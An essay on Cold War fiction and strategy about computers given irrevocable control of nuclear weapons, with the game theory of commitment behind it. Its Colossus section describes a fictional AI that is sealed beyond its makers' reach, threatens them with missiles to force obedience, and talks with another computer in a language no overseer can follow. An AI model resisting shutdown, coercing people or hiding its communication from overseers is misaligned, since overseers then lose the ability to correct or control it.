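# Cold War fiction of computers given irrevocable control of weapons

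## Nuclear deterrence and the role given to computers

Several Cold War writers and film-makers imagined a computer with irrevocable control of nuclear weapons. The people who granted this control could not take it back, or could do so only with catastrophic results. The best-known examples are Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its film version (1970), *WarGames* (1983), and *The Terminator* (1984) with its sequels. The plots depend on the logic of nuclear deterrence, particularly the fear that an enemy might destroy a country's leaders before they could order retaliation.

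### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect an unacceptable response. It therefore depends on credibility, which is how far the target of a threat believes that the other side will carry it out. Nuclear threats are weak in this respect because retaliation after an attack cannot bring back the dead, and a surviving leader might see no reason to go through with it. The American strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling asked whether a threat that nobody can call off would solve this problem.

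A more practical worry was whether a country could still retaliate after being attacked. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the view, held by many at the time, that two nuclear powers would automatically hold each other in check. Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, thought that counting each side's bombs missed the point, since one outdated bomb could destroy many aircraft and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, a country needed "a capability to strike second", meaning that it could retaliate after absorbing one. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike.

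The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten aircraft were at separate bases in very strong shelters, each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, pass the enemy's air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters. A force that fails any of these does not deter. The fictional machines are an answer to the third hurdle, making and sending the order.

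Under mutual assured destruction, two hostile countries each have a dependable second strike, meaning that each can destroy the other even after being hit first, so neither gains by starting a war. Donald Brennan, a strategist at Kahn's Hudson Institute, coined the phrase in 1962 as a criticism, so that the initials would spell "mad". Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol around 1960, did much to create this condition because an attacker could not find them to destroy them.

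Deterrence depends on how leaders judge their alternatives. Wohlstetter called it a matter of comparative risks. A government that expects disaster if it waits may decide that attacking first is less dangerous.

### Half an hour's warning

Missiles left far less time to respond to an attack than bombers did. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the far north of North America, began operating in 1957. The scientists who proposed it expected three to six hours' notice of a bomber attack over the Pole, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to design it. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985) put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at 30 minutes and that of a missile launched from a submarine just off the American coast at 10 minutes.

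Leaders could not use all of those minutes, because sensors first had to detect the attack. The United States built a set of large radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, to watch for Soviet missiles. The system gave commanders about fifteen minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

The president's airborne command post would have had little time to escape a missile attack. The US Air Force kept a specially fitted Boeing 747 ready to carry the president and secretary of defense away from Washington. The crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines, taxi and take off, while a submarine's missile could reach the airfield within ten minutes. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had therefore kept a second kind of command plane in the air around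 the clock since 1961, always with a general on board.

A decapitation attack aims to destroy a country's leadership or command posts before they can order retaliation. Building more weapons does not protect against it, since a submarine can survive with every missile intact and never receive an order. Wohlstetter recognized in 1958 that the mobile weapons best able to survive an attack were also the hardest to contact afterwards, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio and bomb the communication centres.

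By 1985, Carter reported, some analysts feared that the United States could not retaliate at all after a nuclear attack. He also showed how quickly small risks of failure add up, using an example in which the Soviet Union makes a limited attack, the United States makes a limited reply, and the Soviet Union then stops. This sequence has eight steps, which depend on sensors, leaders, radio links and forces all working. Carter arbitrarily gave each step a 10 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that all eight would succeed was 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 per cent. The figure is not an estimate of the real odds, but it explains why planners distrusted any plan that needed a long chain of people and equipment to work during a nuclear war.

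Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, described the possibility in 1959. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Launch on warning entered US war plans under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. In a crisis, the choice may look like "use 'em or lose 'em", as Ashton Carter put it, if an enemy can destroy the weapons before they are launched.

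The pressure was weaker for submarines, which, Carter pointed out, needed neither fast communications nor reliable warning. A country with missiles at sea could wait, provided that somebody with authority to give the order was still alive and could reach them. The best argument for letting a computer give the order is therefore the risk of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Short missile flight times matter mainly because they make such an attack possible.

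### Fail-safe and fail-deadly design

Designers of any command system have to decide what should happen when contact breaks down. For its bombers, the US Air Force used a procedure it called "fail-safe". On warning of an attack, the crews took off and flew towards their targets, with orders to turn back unless they received a further instruction to go on. They would therefore return if the radio failed or headquarters had been destroyed.

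Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be reliably recalled after launch. Wohlstetter expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before firing a missile than before sending off a bomber, so they would take longer to decide and might never do so.

A fail-deadly system launches its weapons, rather than standing down, if contact or control is lost. For example, a missile base might receive a signal from the capital every hour and fire if the signal stops. An enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying the capital, because that would stop the signal and trigger the launch. But a broken transmitter would also stop the signal and trigger a launch.

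Carter described the military's two duties as "negative control", never firing without an order, and "positive control", reliably firing when a genuine order arrives. Fail-safe design protects negative control at some risk to positive control, while fail-deadly design does the opposite.

Britain's arrangement is close to fail-deadly, but it is not automatic. Rear Admiral John Gower, a former senior Ministry of Defence official responsible for nuclear policy, described it in *United Kingdom* (2019). Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, to guide him if an attack has destroyed both the government and its means of sending orders. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks. Only the prime minister knows what it contains, and it need not order a strike. An enemy planning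 a decapitation strike cannot rule out retaliation, and in Gower's account that possibility deters an attack whatever the prime minister has written.

The British method guards against decapitation but leaves two decisions to people. The prime minister makes one in advance, and the commander makes the other after concluding that the country's leadership has been destroyed. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was more automated.

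### What the computers did

Computers were first used in nuclear defence to track aircraft. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, a committee under the MIT physicist George Valley found that American radars gave almost no protection against low-flying bombers, which could stay below the horizon of the widely spaced stations. The solution was to place many radars close together, but their reports then had to be combined as they arrived. When Valley asked computer manufacturers for a machine fast enough to do this, they took him for a crackpot. He found a half-built one at MIT, and in September 1950 it displayed an aircraft's position from radar signals sent over a telephone line.

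This test led to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, which began to enter service in the late 1950s. Radars sent their data by telephone line to a direction centre, where a computer turned them into tracks on a screen. An Air Force operator selected a track by pointing a light-sensing gun at it, identified the aircraft and assigned fighters to intercept it. The computer then worked out how to guide the fighters to their target. In an early trial, MIT Lincoln Laboratory recounts, the computer sent steering commands straight to the autopilot of a B-26, and the pilot let the autopilot finish the interception once he had sighted the target. A computer was steering a military aircraft towards its target about a decade before *Dr. Strangelove*, though the aircraft had a pilot on board and the system was built for defence.

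According to IBM, which built the computers, SAGE had 27 centres when fully deployed in 1963, each with two complete machines so that one could take over from the other. The system at each centre weighed 250 tons and filled an acre of floor, and the whole project cost around $8 billion by the usual estimate. SAGE could calculate the most effective use of aircraft and missiles against an attack, which is probably the nearest it came to the strategic computers of fiction, although these weapons were only for use against incoming aircraft. By 1963, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes, the main danger had shifted from bombers to missiles, and the system's value was in doubt. Parts of it nevertheless ran into the early 1980s.

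A separate network centred on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, warned of missile attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two US senators, described the network in detail after false alarms in the summer of 1980. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars then tracked the missile, so two kinds of sensor, relying on different physical effects, had to agree. Computers analysed the data and passed them to four command posts, where officers compared what they had received.

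If the data were ambiguous or alarming, the officers held a conference. A second kind of conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third kind, which nobody had ever called, would bring in the president.

The senators concluded that the country was dependent on computers but "not controlled by them", since only trained staff could direct any response to a warning. They had reason to reassure the public, but the formal rules support their conclusion. Only the president and the secretary of defense, or their successors, had authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and no computer in SAGE or at NORAD could give that order. But the people in charge would have relied on computers for much of their information. A president with ten minutes to decide would have had little to go on except what the warning network reported.

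### The four fictional machines

The machines of the four stories have the power that the real ones lacked, and each has some protection against being switched off.

| Work | Date | What the machine controls | What stops people switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* (the doomsday machine) | 1964 | Buried Soviet bombs that would make the Earth's surface uninhabitable | Any attempt to disarm it sets off the bombs |
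| *Colossus* (Colossus) | Novel 1966, film 1970 | The American nuclear missile force | It sits behind sealed defences and fires missiles if people disobey it |
| *WarGames* (the WOPR) | 1983 | The launch of American land-based missiles | The silos would respond to its shutdown as if an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and launch |
| *The Terminator* and sequels (Skynet) | From 1984 | American strategic weapons | It answers an attempt to shut it down with nuclear war |

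### Two ways a machine becomes hard to remove

Entrenchment is the process by which a machine becomes costly or dangerous to remove. It can come about in two quite different ways.

The machine is entrenched by commitment from the start. Its builders make it impossible to stop because an enemy may doubt a deterrent that its owner can cancel or that the enemy can disable. The imaginary missile base is a small example. It fires when its hourly signal stops, so cutting it off from headquarters sets it off.

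A useful machine becomes harder to remove over time, even if nobody intends it, as people come to rely on it and lose the means to do without it. IBM counts Sabre, a harmless airline reservation system, among the products of its work on SAGE. An airline that had just installed such a system could return to its old methods within days, but one that had long since thrown out its card files and let its booking clerks go would lose much of its business if it tried.

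The harm from switching off a machine includes any damage it causes in response and the loss of any services it provides. For the missile base, nearly all of the harm would be damage, and it is as great on the first day as it will ever be. For the reservation system, the harm would come from lost services, and it starts small and grows as long as people keep depending on the machine. The remaining questions are which kind of entrenchment the four stories describe and which kind leaves people less chance of regaining control.

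## The strategists' case for a threat no one can call off, and Dr. Strangelove

The Soviet doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is a case of entrenchment by commitment, because its builders made sure that nobody, including themselves, could stop it. American strategists had already worked out why a government might want such a machine. If retaliation is automatic, an enemy cannot count on surviving leaders deciding against it.

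### The credibility problem as a two-step game

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn described the problem from an American president's point of view. A president who calmed down for long enough to think might find revenge less sensible than saving what was left. The passage appears in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books. (John is not the Albert Wohlstetter who wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.) The political scientist Dan Lindley adds that retaliation would risk further strikes and more fallout. His paper, *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (2009), is for teachers who show *Dr. Strangelove* in class.

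The problem can be stated precisely as a two-move game. The attacker moves first and either attacks or keeps the peace. After an attack, the victim either retaliates or does nothing. The payoffs are invented, with peace worth zero to both sides.

| What happens | Attacker gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −110 |

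Solving such a game means starting with the last move. When the victim's turn comes, the attack has already happened, and the choice is between −100 for doing nothing and −110 for retaliating. The victim does nothing. The attacker can work this out in advance, so it compares +10 for attacking with 0 for peace, and attacks. Even a huge arsenal that survived intact makes no difference, because using it would only make things worse for the victim.

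Now suppose the victim has connected its weapons to a machine that fires whenever an attack arrives, and the attacker knows this. The victim no longer has a second move. The attacker must choose between −100 and 0, so it keeps the peace and both sides get 0. The victim is 100 units better off for giving up the option to do nothing after an attack, even though it would have wanted to take that option once attacked.

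The machine is a commitment device, a way of removing or penalising one's own later options so that others believe a threat or promise. If it works, it never fires, so its owner never suffers the −110 and would be no worse off if the punishment were far larger. This reasoning can make an otherwise absurd weapon, one that kills everybody, look reasonable on paper.

### Schelling on giving up control

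The economist Thomas Schelling set out the general theory of such arrangements in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He was interested in threats that a person would not want to carry out, either before the event or after it. Such a person may still have good reason to bind himself to the threat, because it works only if others believe it.

Schelling gave everyday examples of this. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop forces the other driver to give way, if the other driver notices. A person who carries explosives in plain view, so that any struggle would kill both him and his assailant, may be safer than one who keeps control over whether they go off. In each case, one person gives up the power to prevent a disaster and leaves the opponent with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid it.

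Schelling also explained why exceptions weaken a threat. Once a forbidden act has occurred, both sides want to avoid the punishment, so both will look for a reason the threat does not apply. An opponent who sees such a loophole in advance will expect to use it. Schelling concluded that, to be most credible, a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". It should also refer to visible acts rather than intentions, even if this makes the line somewhat arbitrary. A computer with a fixed list of conditions would meet both requirements better than any human official.

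Schelling took this reasoning to its extreme in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that if the United States could arrange matters so that it would have to blow up the world when the Soviet Union broke some rule, it would never have to do it, and "we would not even be crazy to arrange it so". His argument required that the Soviet leaders understand what would follow from breaking the rule and have control over themselves.

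Schelling did not think the United States could make such a threat believable. The Soviets would expect the Americans to think it over and find a way to give them, in his children's phrase, "one more chance". Nikita Khrushchev had tried to create the impression of an automatic response in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues at the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling doubted that Washington should rest its own deterrent on a similar performance. But the episode shows that, five years before Dr. Strangelove, the leader of a nuclear power saw some advantage in claiming that the decision was out of his hands.

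### One chance in eleven

The machine in the game retaliates with certainty, which is much more than deterrence requires. Let *p* be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. An attack then has an expected value to the attacker of

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is negative whenever *p* is greater than 10/110, or 1 in 11, so an attacker who is 90 per cent sure of getting away with it should still keep the peace. Schelling derived the general rule that if the punishment is *X* times as large as the gain from an unpunished attack, the chance of punishment has to exceed 1/(1 + *X*) to deter the attack. Here *X* is 10.

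Schelling called one way of using this fact "the threat that leaves something to chance". Most threats have to take the form "I will", since saying "I may" admits that one has kept the power to back out. But Schelling noticed that a threat can work without a firm commitment if the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. The threatener then says, in effect, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". The uncertainty might come from an accident, a third party or flaws in how a government makes decisions under pressure. American troops in Europe could deter a Soviet advance in this way, even if nobody believed that an American president would calmly choose destruction. Schelling compared the troops to a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war.

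Such a threat is also safer if it fails. If it carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

The nuclear powers arguably had their one chance in eleven without building anything special. A surviving president might retaliate out of anger or duty, and a British submarine commander might open the prime minister's letter and find an order to fire. Kahn held a related view, that a small risk of utter destruction might deter nations better than a certain but smaller loss.

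Defenders of certain retaliation have two good replies. First, the figure of 1 in 11 depends on how much the attacker values conquest, which the victim can only guess. A government that valued it at 50 instead of 10 would attack unless it thought the chance of retaliation was above one in three. Second, the figure holds only if the attacker is content with peace, and in a crisis it may not be. If it fears a first strike by the other side and values waiting at −50, then even with conquest valued at 10, the chance of retaliation must be above 60/110, or about 55 per cent, to deter it.

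That second reply is limited, however, because if the attacker thinks that waiting is as bad as being hit, at −100, even certain retaliation only makes the two choices equal. An automatic machine would only frighten such an enemy further. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article on accidental war, recommended instead that both sides have forces that can survive an attack, so that neither has to hurry and each knows that the other does not have to either.

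### The price of a false trigger

A machine that always retaliates when it detects an attack will also retaliate after a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one in thirty years is then about 26 per cent (1 minus 0.99 to the thirtieth power), and after 69 years it passes one half.

The game gives a rough estimate of when the machine is worth having. If a false trigger means the same loss as a full nuclear exchange, 110 units, the owner's expected loss from false triggers is 1.1 units a year. The victim of an attack loses 100 units, so the machine is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than 1.1 percentage points. A country whose ordinary forces already keep that chance below 1 per cent would lose by building it. If the weapon kills everyone, the loss from a false trigger is far greater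 than 110 units, and the machine would have to prevent correspondingly more attacks.

Schelling analysed this kind of risk too. His example was a watchdog whose readiness to bite innocent passers-by rises in proportion to its readiness to bite intruders. The owner should want the mildest dog that still keeps burglars away. Similarly, an engineer could make the retaliation machine draw lots and fire on only one trigger in ten. An attacker would then expect to lose 1 unit by attacking, so deterrence would still hold. The yearly risk of a false launch would fall to 0.1 per cent, and the thirty-year risk to about 3 per cent. The margin is thin, since an attacker who valued success at 12 instead of 10 would go ahead. Certain retaliation would deter that attacker too, but with ten times the yearly risk of a false launch.

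Kahn asked people to make a similar choice between two systems. One was invulnerable to attack but carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war. The other was safe from accidents, but a clever enemy could defeat it. John Wohlstetter records that most people preferred the second.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn invented the doomsday machine to take the logic of certain retaliation to its extreme. He described it in a chapter of *On Thermonuclear War*, part of which *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that the United States could spend perhaps $10 billion to build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers might bury it thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, and link it to a computer that received reports from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the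 United States, the computer would set off the device. Kahn wrote that, leaving aside problems such as coding errors, the machine would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

He then asked what would happen if a government used the idea against lesser offences, a version he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect any violation. It would respond to a violation by blowing up the world. With this machine in place, Americans could forget about defence, but the Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

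Elsewhere in the book Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is hard to beat on the first four. Its risk of accidents would depend on the sensors and the programming. It is not controllable, and this was Kahn's main reason for rejecting it. The machine might make deterrence as likely as possible to work, but he insisted on asking what would happen if deterrence failed. The device would then kill too many people, and "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene.

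He would still have objected if a person controlled the trigger. He thought neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. If leaders had to choose between a doomsday machine, a large risk of surprise attack, and near-surrender, he expected few to choose the machine. He had once been wary of mentioning the idea in case some colonel wrote an official requirement for it, but to his surprise, everyone he spoke to found it unacceptable.

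Kahn also wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's population "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". The two-step game includes only the attacker and the victim, but a false trigger would kill everyone else as well.

Kahn was mainly criticizing a policy that many of his contemporaries accepted, in which each side can destroy the other and will do so automatically in any war. He called this a Homicide Pact Machine. It has many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a milder form. He remarked that its main advantage was that people would not be killed by their own equipment, a distinction he said mattered to practical men if not to intellectuals. He wanted readers who recoiled from the doomsday machine to reconsider the strategy they already had. Many later mistook him for an advocate of the doomsday machine, partly because of *Dr. Strangelove*.

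### From Red Alert to Dr. Strangelove

*Dr. Strangelove* began as an adaptation of *Red Alert*, a serious thriller that the British writer Peter George published in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, an American general believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that the United States can fight it on favorable terms only by striking first, so he finds a way to commit the country to an attack on his own initiative.

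In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, which first appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Schelling called the novel more thoughtful than any non-fiction then available on how a war might start. He admired its focus on the system rather than the personalities, and he thought its climax, in which the American and Soviet governments bargain at the last minute, was a unique study of the brink of war.

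Stanley Kubrick read the review when the London newspaper *The Observer* reprinted it. He asked George to write a screenplay, and the two men then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other nuclear strategists, Morton Halperin and William Kaufmann. According to a newspaper interview with Schelling, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick*, the novel's story no longer seemed plausible because it relied on bombers, and long-range missiles were replacing them as the main means of delivery. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled. They concluded that the war could not start without somebody crazy in the Air Force, and Kubrick and George then decided to make a "nightmare comedy".

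Schelling said again in a 2013 oral history interview that he had influenced Kubrick and served as a consultant, according to The India Forum (2025). Both accounts rest on his own memory, decades after the event. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, writes that Kubrick took the name and concept of the doomsday machine from Kahn after discussing it with him.

The film changes the general into Jack D. Ripper, who believes that the fluoridation of water is a communist plot, so the audience can blame the catastrophe on a lunatic. Yet his method is still the one that Schelling analysed, which is to leave his own side no way to retreat. Ripper sends 34 bombers to attack the Soviet Union, keeps the recall code to himself and seals off his base. He expects the president to see that only an all-out attack can save the country from Soviet retaliation.

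### The War Room scene

Most of the argument about deterrence in *Dr. Strangelove* takes place in the Pentagon's War Room, where President Merkin Muffley learns what has happened. The screenplay, by Kubrick, Southern and George, gives the Americans an irrevocable system before it introduces the Soviet one. General Buck Turgidson explains that Plan R allows a lower commander to order nuclear retaliation if an attack has disrupted the chain of command. Muffley himself approved the plan after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility. It was meant to persuade the Soviets that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation.

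The bombers also carry a device that blocks any radio message without a secret three-letter prefix, so the enemy cannot send false orders. Trying every combination would take two and a half days. Lindley points out that delegating authority and blocking false messages each seem sensible, but together they make Ripper's order nearly impossible to reverse.

Muffley telephones the Soviet premier to offer help in shooting the planes down. The Soviet ambassador then reveals the doomsday machine. It consists of hydrogen bombs in a jacket of "cobalt thorium G", an invented material, and its fallout would make the surface of the Earth "as dead as the moon" within ten months. The machine will go off by itself if the bombers complete their attack or if anyone tries to disarm it.

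Muffley calls this "absolute madness" and asks why anyone would build it. The ambassador replies that the machine cost a small fraction of what his country had been spending on defence in a year, at a time when its people wanted nylons and washing machines. The deciding factor, he says, was a *New York Times* report that the United States was working on something similar, which raised the fear of a "doomsday gap". Muffley has never heard of any such project. The scene mocks the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s, but it also bears out Kahn's prediction of a race. Lindley notes that neither side gains anything from a second machine that destroys the world, but Turgidson still wishes he had one.

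Dr. Strangelove, President Muffley's scientific adviser, explains how the doomsday machine works. Buried bombs can be any size because nobody has to deliver them. Engineers connect them to a "gigantic complex of computers" and record on tape the exact circumstances in which they are to explode. When Muffley asks how the machine can trigger itself yet be impossible to untrigger, Strangelove answers that this is essential, because deterrence means creating "the fear to attack" in the enemy's mind, and a process that "rules out human meddling" makes the threat convincing.

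Strangelove does not recommend the machine, though. He had commissioned a study of the idea from the "Bland corporation", a parody of RAND, and concluded that it was not a practical deterrent. Much like Kahn, he sets out the case for the device with relish but thinks that nobody should build it.

Then he sees that the Soviets have made the machine pointless by keeping it secret. They meant to announce it at a Party Congress the following Monday, because the premier "loves surprises". In the terms of the game, the victim has given up its second move but the attacker still believes it has one, so the machine is just as dangerous but doesn't deter an attack. Jason Collins sets this scene as a problem for students in *Game theory exercises*, and answers that a commitment has to be both observable and irreversible to be effective.

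An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture draws five requirements for a commitment from the scene. The commitment should be severe, irreversible, clear to the other side, something no sane person would do, and practical, meaning that the punishment is not too harsh. The Soviet machine is neither clear to the other side nor practical, so Monday's announcement would have fixed only one of its faults.

Even announcing the machine might not have deterred the attack. The machine threatens the American government, which never wanted a war. Ripper did want one, and Schelling had observed that "madmen, like small children, can often not be controlled by threats". The Americans in the film also meet neither of Schelling's conditions for a threat to blow up the world, since they do not know about the machine and the president cannot control his own bombers. A public announcement could still have helped by persuading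 Muffley to cancel Plan R before Ripper used it.

The Soviets would also have had to prove that the machine was real. Turgidson's first reaction is to call it "an obvious commie trick". An enemy facing an irrevocable machine need not wonder whether a leader would retaliate, but may doubt that the machine exists or that it really has no off switch. Schelling had observed that, for weapons generally, the evidence that would convince an enemy may also help him defeat the weapon. If the Soviets had shown American inspectors the wiring, they would also have shown them how to disable the machine.

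### The automatic trigger and the bar on disarming

The film's machine goes off if an enemy attacks or if anyone tampers with it. Designers could adopt either feature without the other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2012) mentions both when he opens his discussion in *Commitment* with the film.

| | The owner can disarm it | Any attempt to disarm it sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide whether to fire** | An ordinary arsenal. Leaders may decide not to retaliate | Saboteurs cannot disable it, but leaders may still decide not to retaliate |
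| **It fires automatically** | It can retaliate after the leaders are dead, but living leaders may switch it off in time | The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* |

The automatic trigger deals with decapitation, because it needs no surviving leader. It also deals with a leader who would rather not retaliate, but only if that leader has no time to intervene. Suppose the victim learns of an attack an hour before it arrives and can still switch the machine off. The victim can then choose again whether to retaliate, and it disarms the machine because it prefers −100 to −110. The attacker foresees this and attacks. Preventing the victim from disarming the machine removes this incentive to attack.

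A bar on disarming the machine also protects its owner from pressure before any attack. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening such a driver, and an enemy would gain nothing by threatening a government that could not disarm its machine. If an attack came without warning and the machine responded at once, the bar would be useful only for resisting pressure and sabotage.

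In the film, an accident ends the world because no one can disarm the machine. When Muffley telephones, the bombers are at least an hour from their targets, and both governments know the attack is a mistake and want to stop it. Schelling had pointed out that after a threat has failed but before anyone carries it out, the two sides share an interest in undoing it. The call takes place at this stage. If the machine had been automatic but possible to disarm, the Soviets could have switched it off and accepted the loss of whatever the bombers hit. Because they can't, they help shoot the planes down. A British officer works out the recall code, but one damaged bomber does not receive it, and its bomb sets off the machine.

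A defender of the bar could reply that if the Soviets would disarm the machine for a genuine accident, an enemy could stage one. It could launch its bombers, telephone to say it was a mistake, and follow with a full attack once the machine was off. Turgidson proposes something very similar when, within minutes of hearing about Ripper's order, he urges the president to exploit it by destroying the Soviet missiles on the ground. An exception for mistakes is the kind of loophole Schelling warned against, and it would make the machine's threat less credible.

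But this answer is weaker than it seems, because even a modest fear of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker. Suppose people could catch and cancel nine false triggers out of ten. With the earlier figure of 1 per cent a year, the risk over thirty years would fall from 26 per cent to about 3 per cent. An enemy counting on the off switch would have to be more than ten-elevenths sure that the Soviets would use it in time. Some enemies might be that confident, but a government that kept the switch would lose much less in deterrence than it gained in safety.

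Schelling had argued in his review that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He meant that an accident leads to war only if somebody responds by attacking, so governments should pay attention to the decision as well as the accident. The doomsday machine removes the decision. Unlike the computer in *Colossus*, it has no mind or aims. An attempt to disarm it sets it off because that is one of the conditions on its tape, not because the machine resists as a person would. The conditions refer to acts, as Schelling said they should, and Ripper's bomb satisfies them just as a planned attack would.

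## Colossus: a deterrent turned on its owners

The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* can do only one thing, and nobody chooses when it happens. The computer in the British novelist D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), filmed by Joseph Sargent in 1970, has equally irrevocable power but can choose how to use it. The American government gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that no enemy can interfere. Colossus then uses the missiles to force both superpowers to obey it. The strategists' two-step game leaves out the story's objection that a power to retaliate can threaten anyone within its reach, including the people who built it.

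### Why the president gives up control

In the novel, the president of the United States of North America is eager to switch the machine on. *The Colossus Trilogy* (Dellinger, 2019) describes its purpose as reacting automatically to nuclear aggression. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the president dismisses them. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the president's announcement that the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine" since eight o'clock that morning.

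According to Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction* (2024), the government in the film hands over control of its weapons to eliminate human error. In the novel, the government also expects a logical machine without emotions to make the world safer, and the president is glad to be rid of the burden of deciding.

Kahn and Schelling worried that an enemy might not expect a leader to retaliate, whereas the fear behind Colossus is more that a leader might fire by mistake or in a panic. A government could reduce that risk by using a computer as an adviser that the president can overrule. But a frightened president could then overrule good advice, and he would still bear the burden of the decision. The president and his officials can get everything they want from the machine only by giving up the power to stop it.

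The argument from human error has a weakness, however, because people also designed Colossus, and their mistakes can't be corrected if nobody can get at it. Forbin misjudges the machine from the start. Its first message after activation reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, which the CIA had failed to identify, and in the film he can say only that Colossus may be "built better than we thought".

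### A fortress with its builders outside

The film begins with Forbin alone inside the machine, switching it on. According to the University of Southern California's essay on the film, *Colossus*, he finishes by flipping a switch marked "Danger Radiation" on a remote control. From then on, radiation protects Colossus from everyone, including him. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's equivalent boast that "no human being can touch Colossus".

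Each of the defences makes sense against an enemy, and each also works against the Americans.

| Protection | Effect on an enemy | Effect on the makers |
|---|---|---|
| A site deep under the Rocky Mountains | Bombs cannot destroy the computer | American bombs cannot destroy it either |
| Its own nuclear reactor | There is no outside power supply to cut | Engineers cannot turn off the electricity |
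| A radiation barrier | Saboteurs cannot get in | Repair crews cannot get in |
| Backup systems | Damage to one satellite does not blind it | Disconnecting one satellite does not blind it |
| Sensors that monitor communications worldwide | It can detect preparations for an attack | It can detect plans to disable it |
| Missiles in many separate silos | No single strike can destroy them all | No single act of sabotage can disarm them all |

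The best explanation for why the makers of Colossus kept no override key is that an enemy could steal it, bribe its holder or force the government to use it. A machine that has to keep working whatever the enemy does would therefore have to ignore its makers whenever an enemy might be behind their orders, and if it could not tell when that was so, it would always have to ignore them.

By this argument, a government has to exclude itself completely only if it wants perfect protection against enemies, and it can settle for less. Suppose that switching Colossus off required several officials to turn keys, and that the order took effect only a week later. A thief planning a surprise attack would gain little, because the government would have a week to notice and cancel the order. An enemy might still bully the government into turning the keys, so the deterrent would be a little weaker. But the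 makers could correct their mistakes, provided that the machine did not treat the order as an attack.

Although Colossus is sealed inside a mountain, it depends on people outside to maintain the missiles and communication lines, and on programmers to feed it data. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a study of the film on the design blog Sci-fi Interfaces, points out that Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them. Forbin and his colleagues therefore try to regain control through the lines, the programs and the missiles.

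### Cutting the link to Guardian

Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, ask to communicate. According to TCM's synopsis, *The Forbin Project*, both governments allow this after taking precautions to protect their secrets. The computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus within an hour, and are soon using a language that nobody else can understand. The American president and the Soviet leader fear that the computers are exchanging military secrets, so they agree to cut the connection.

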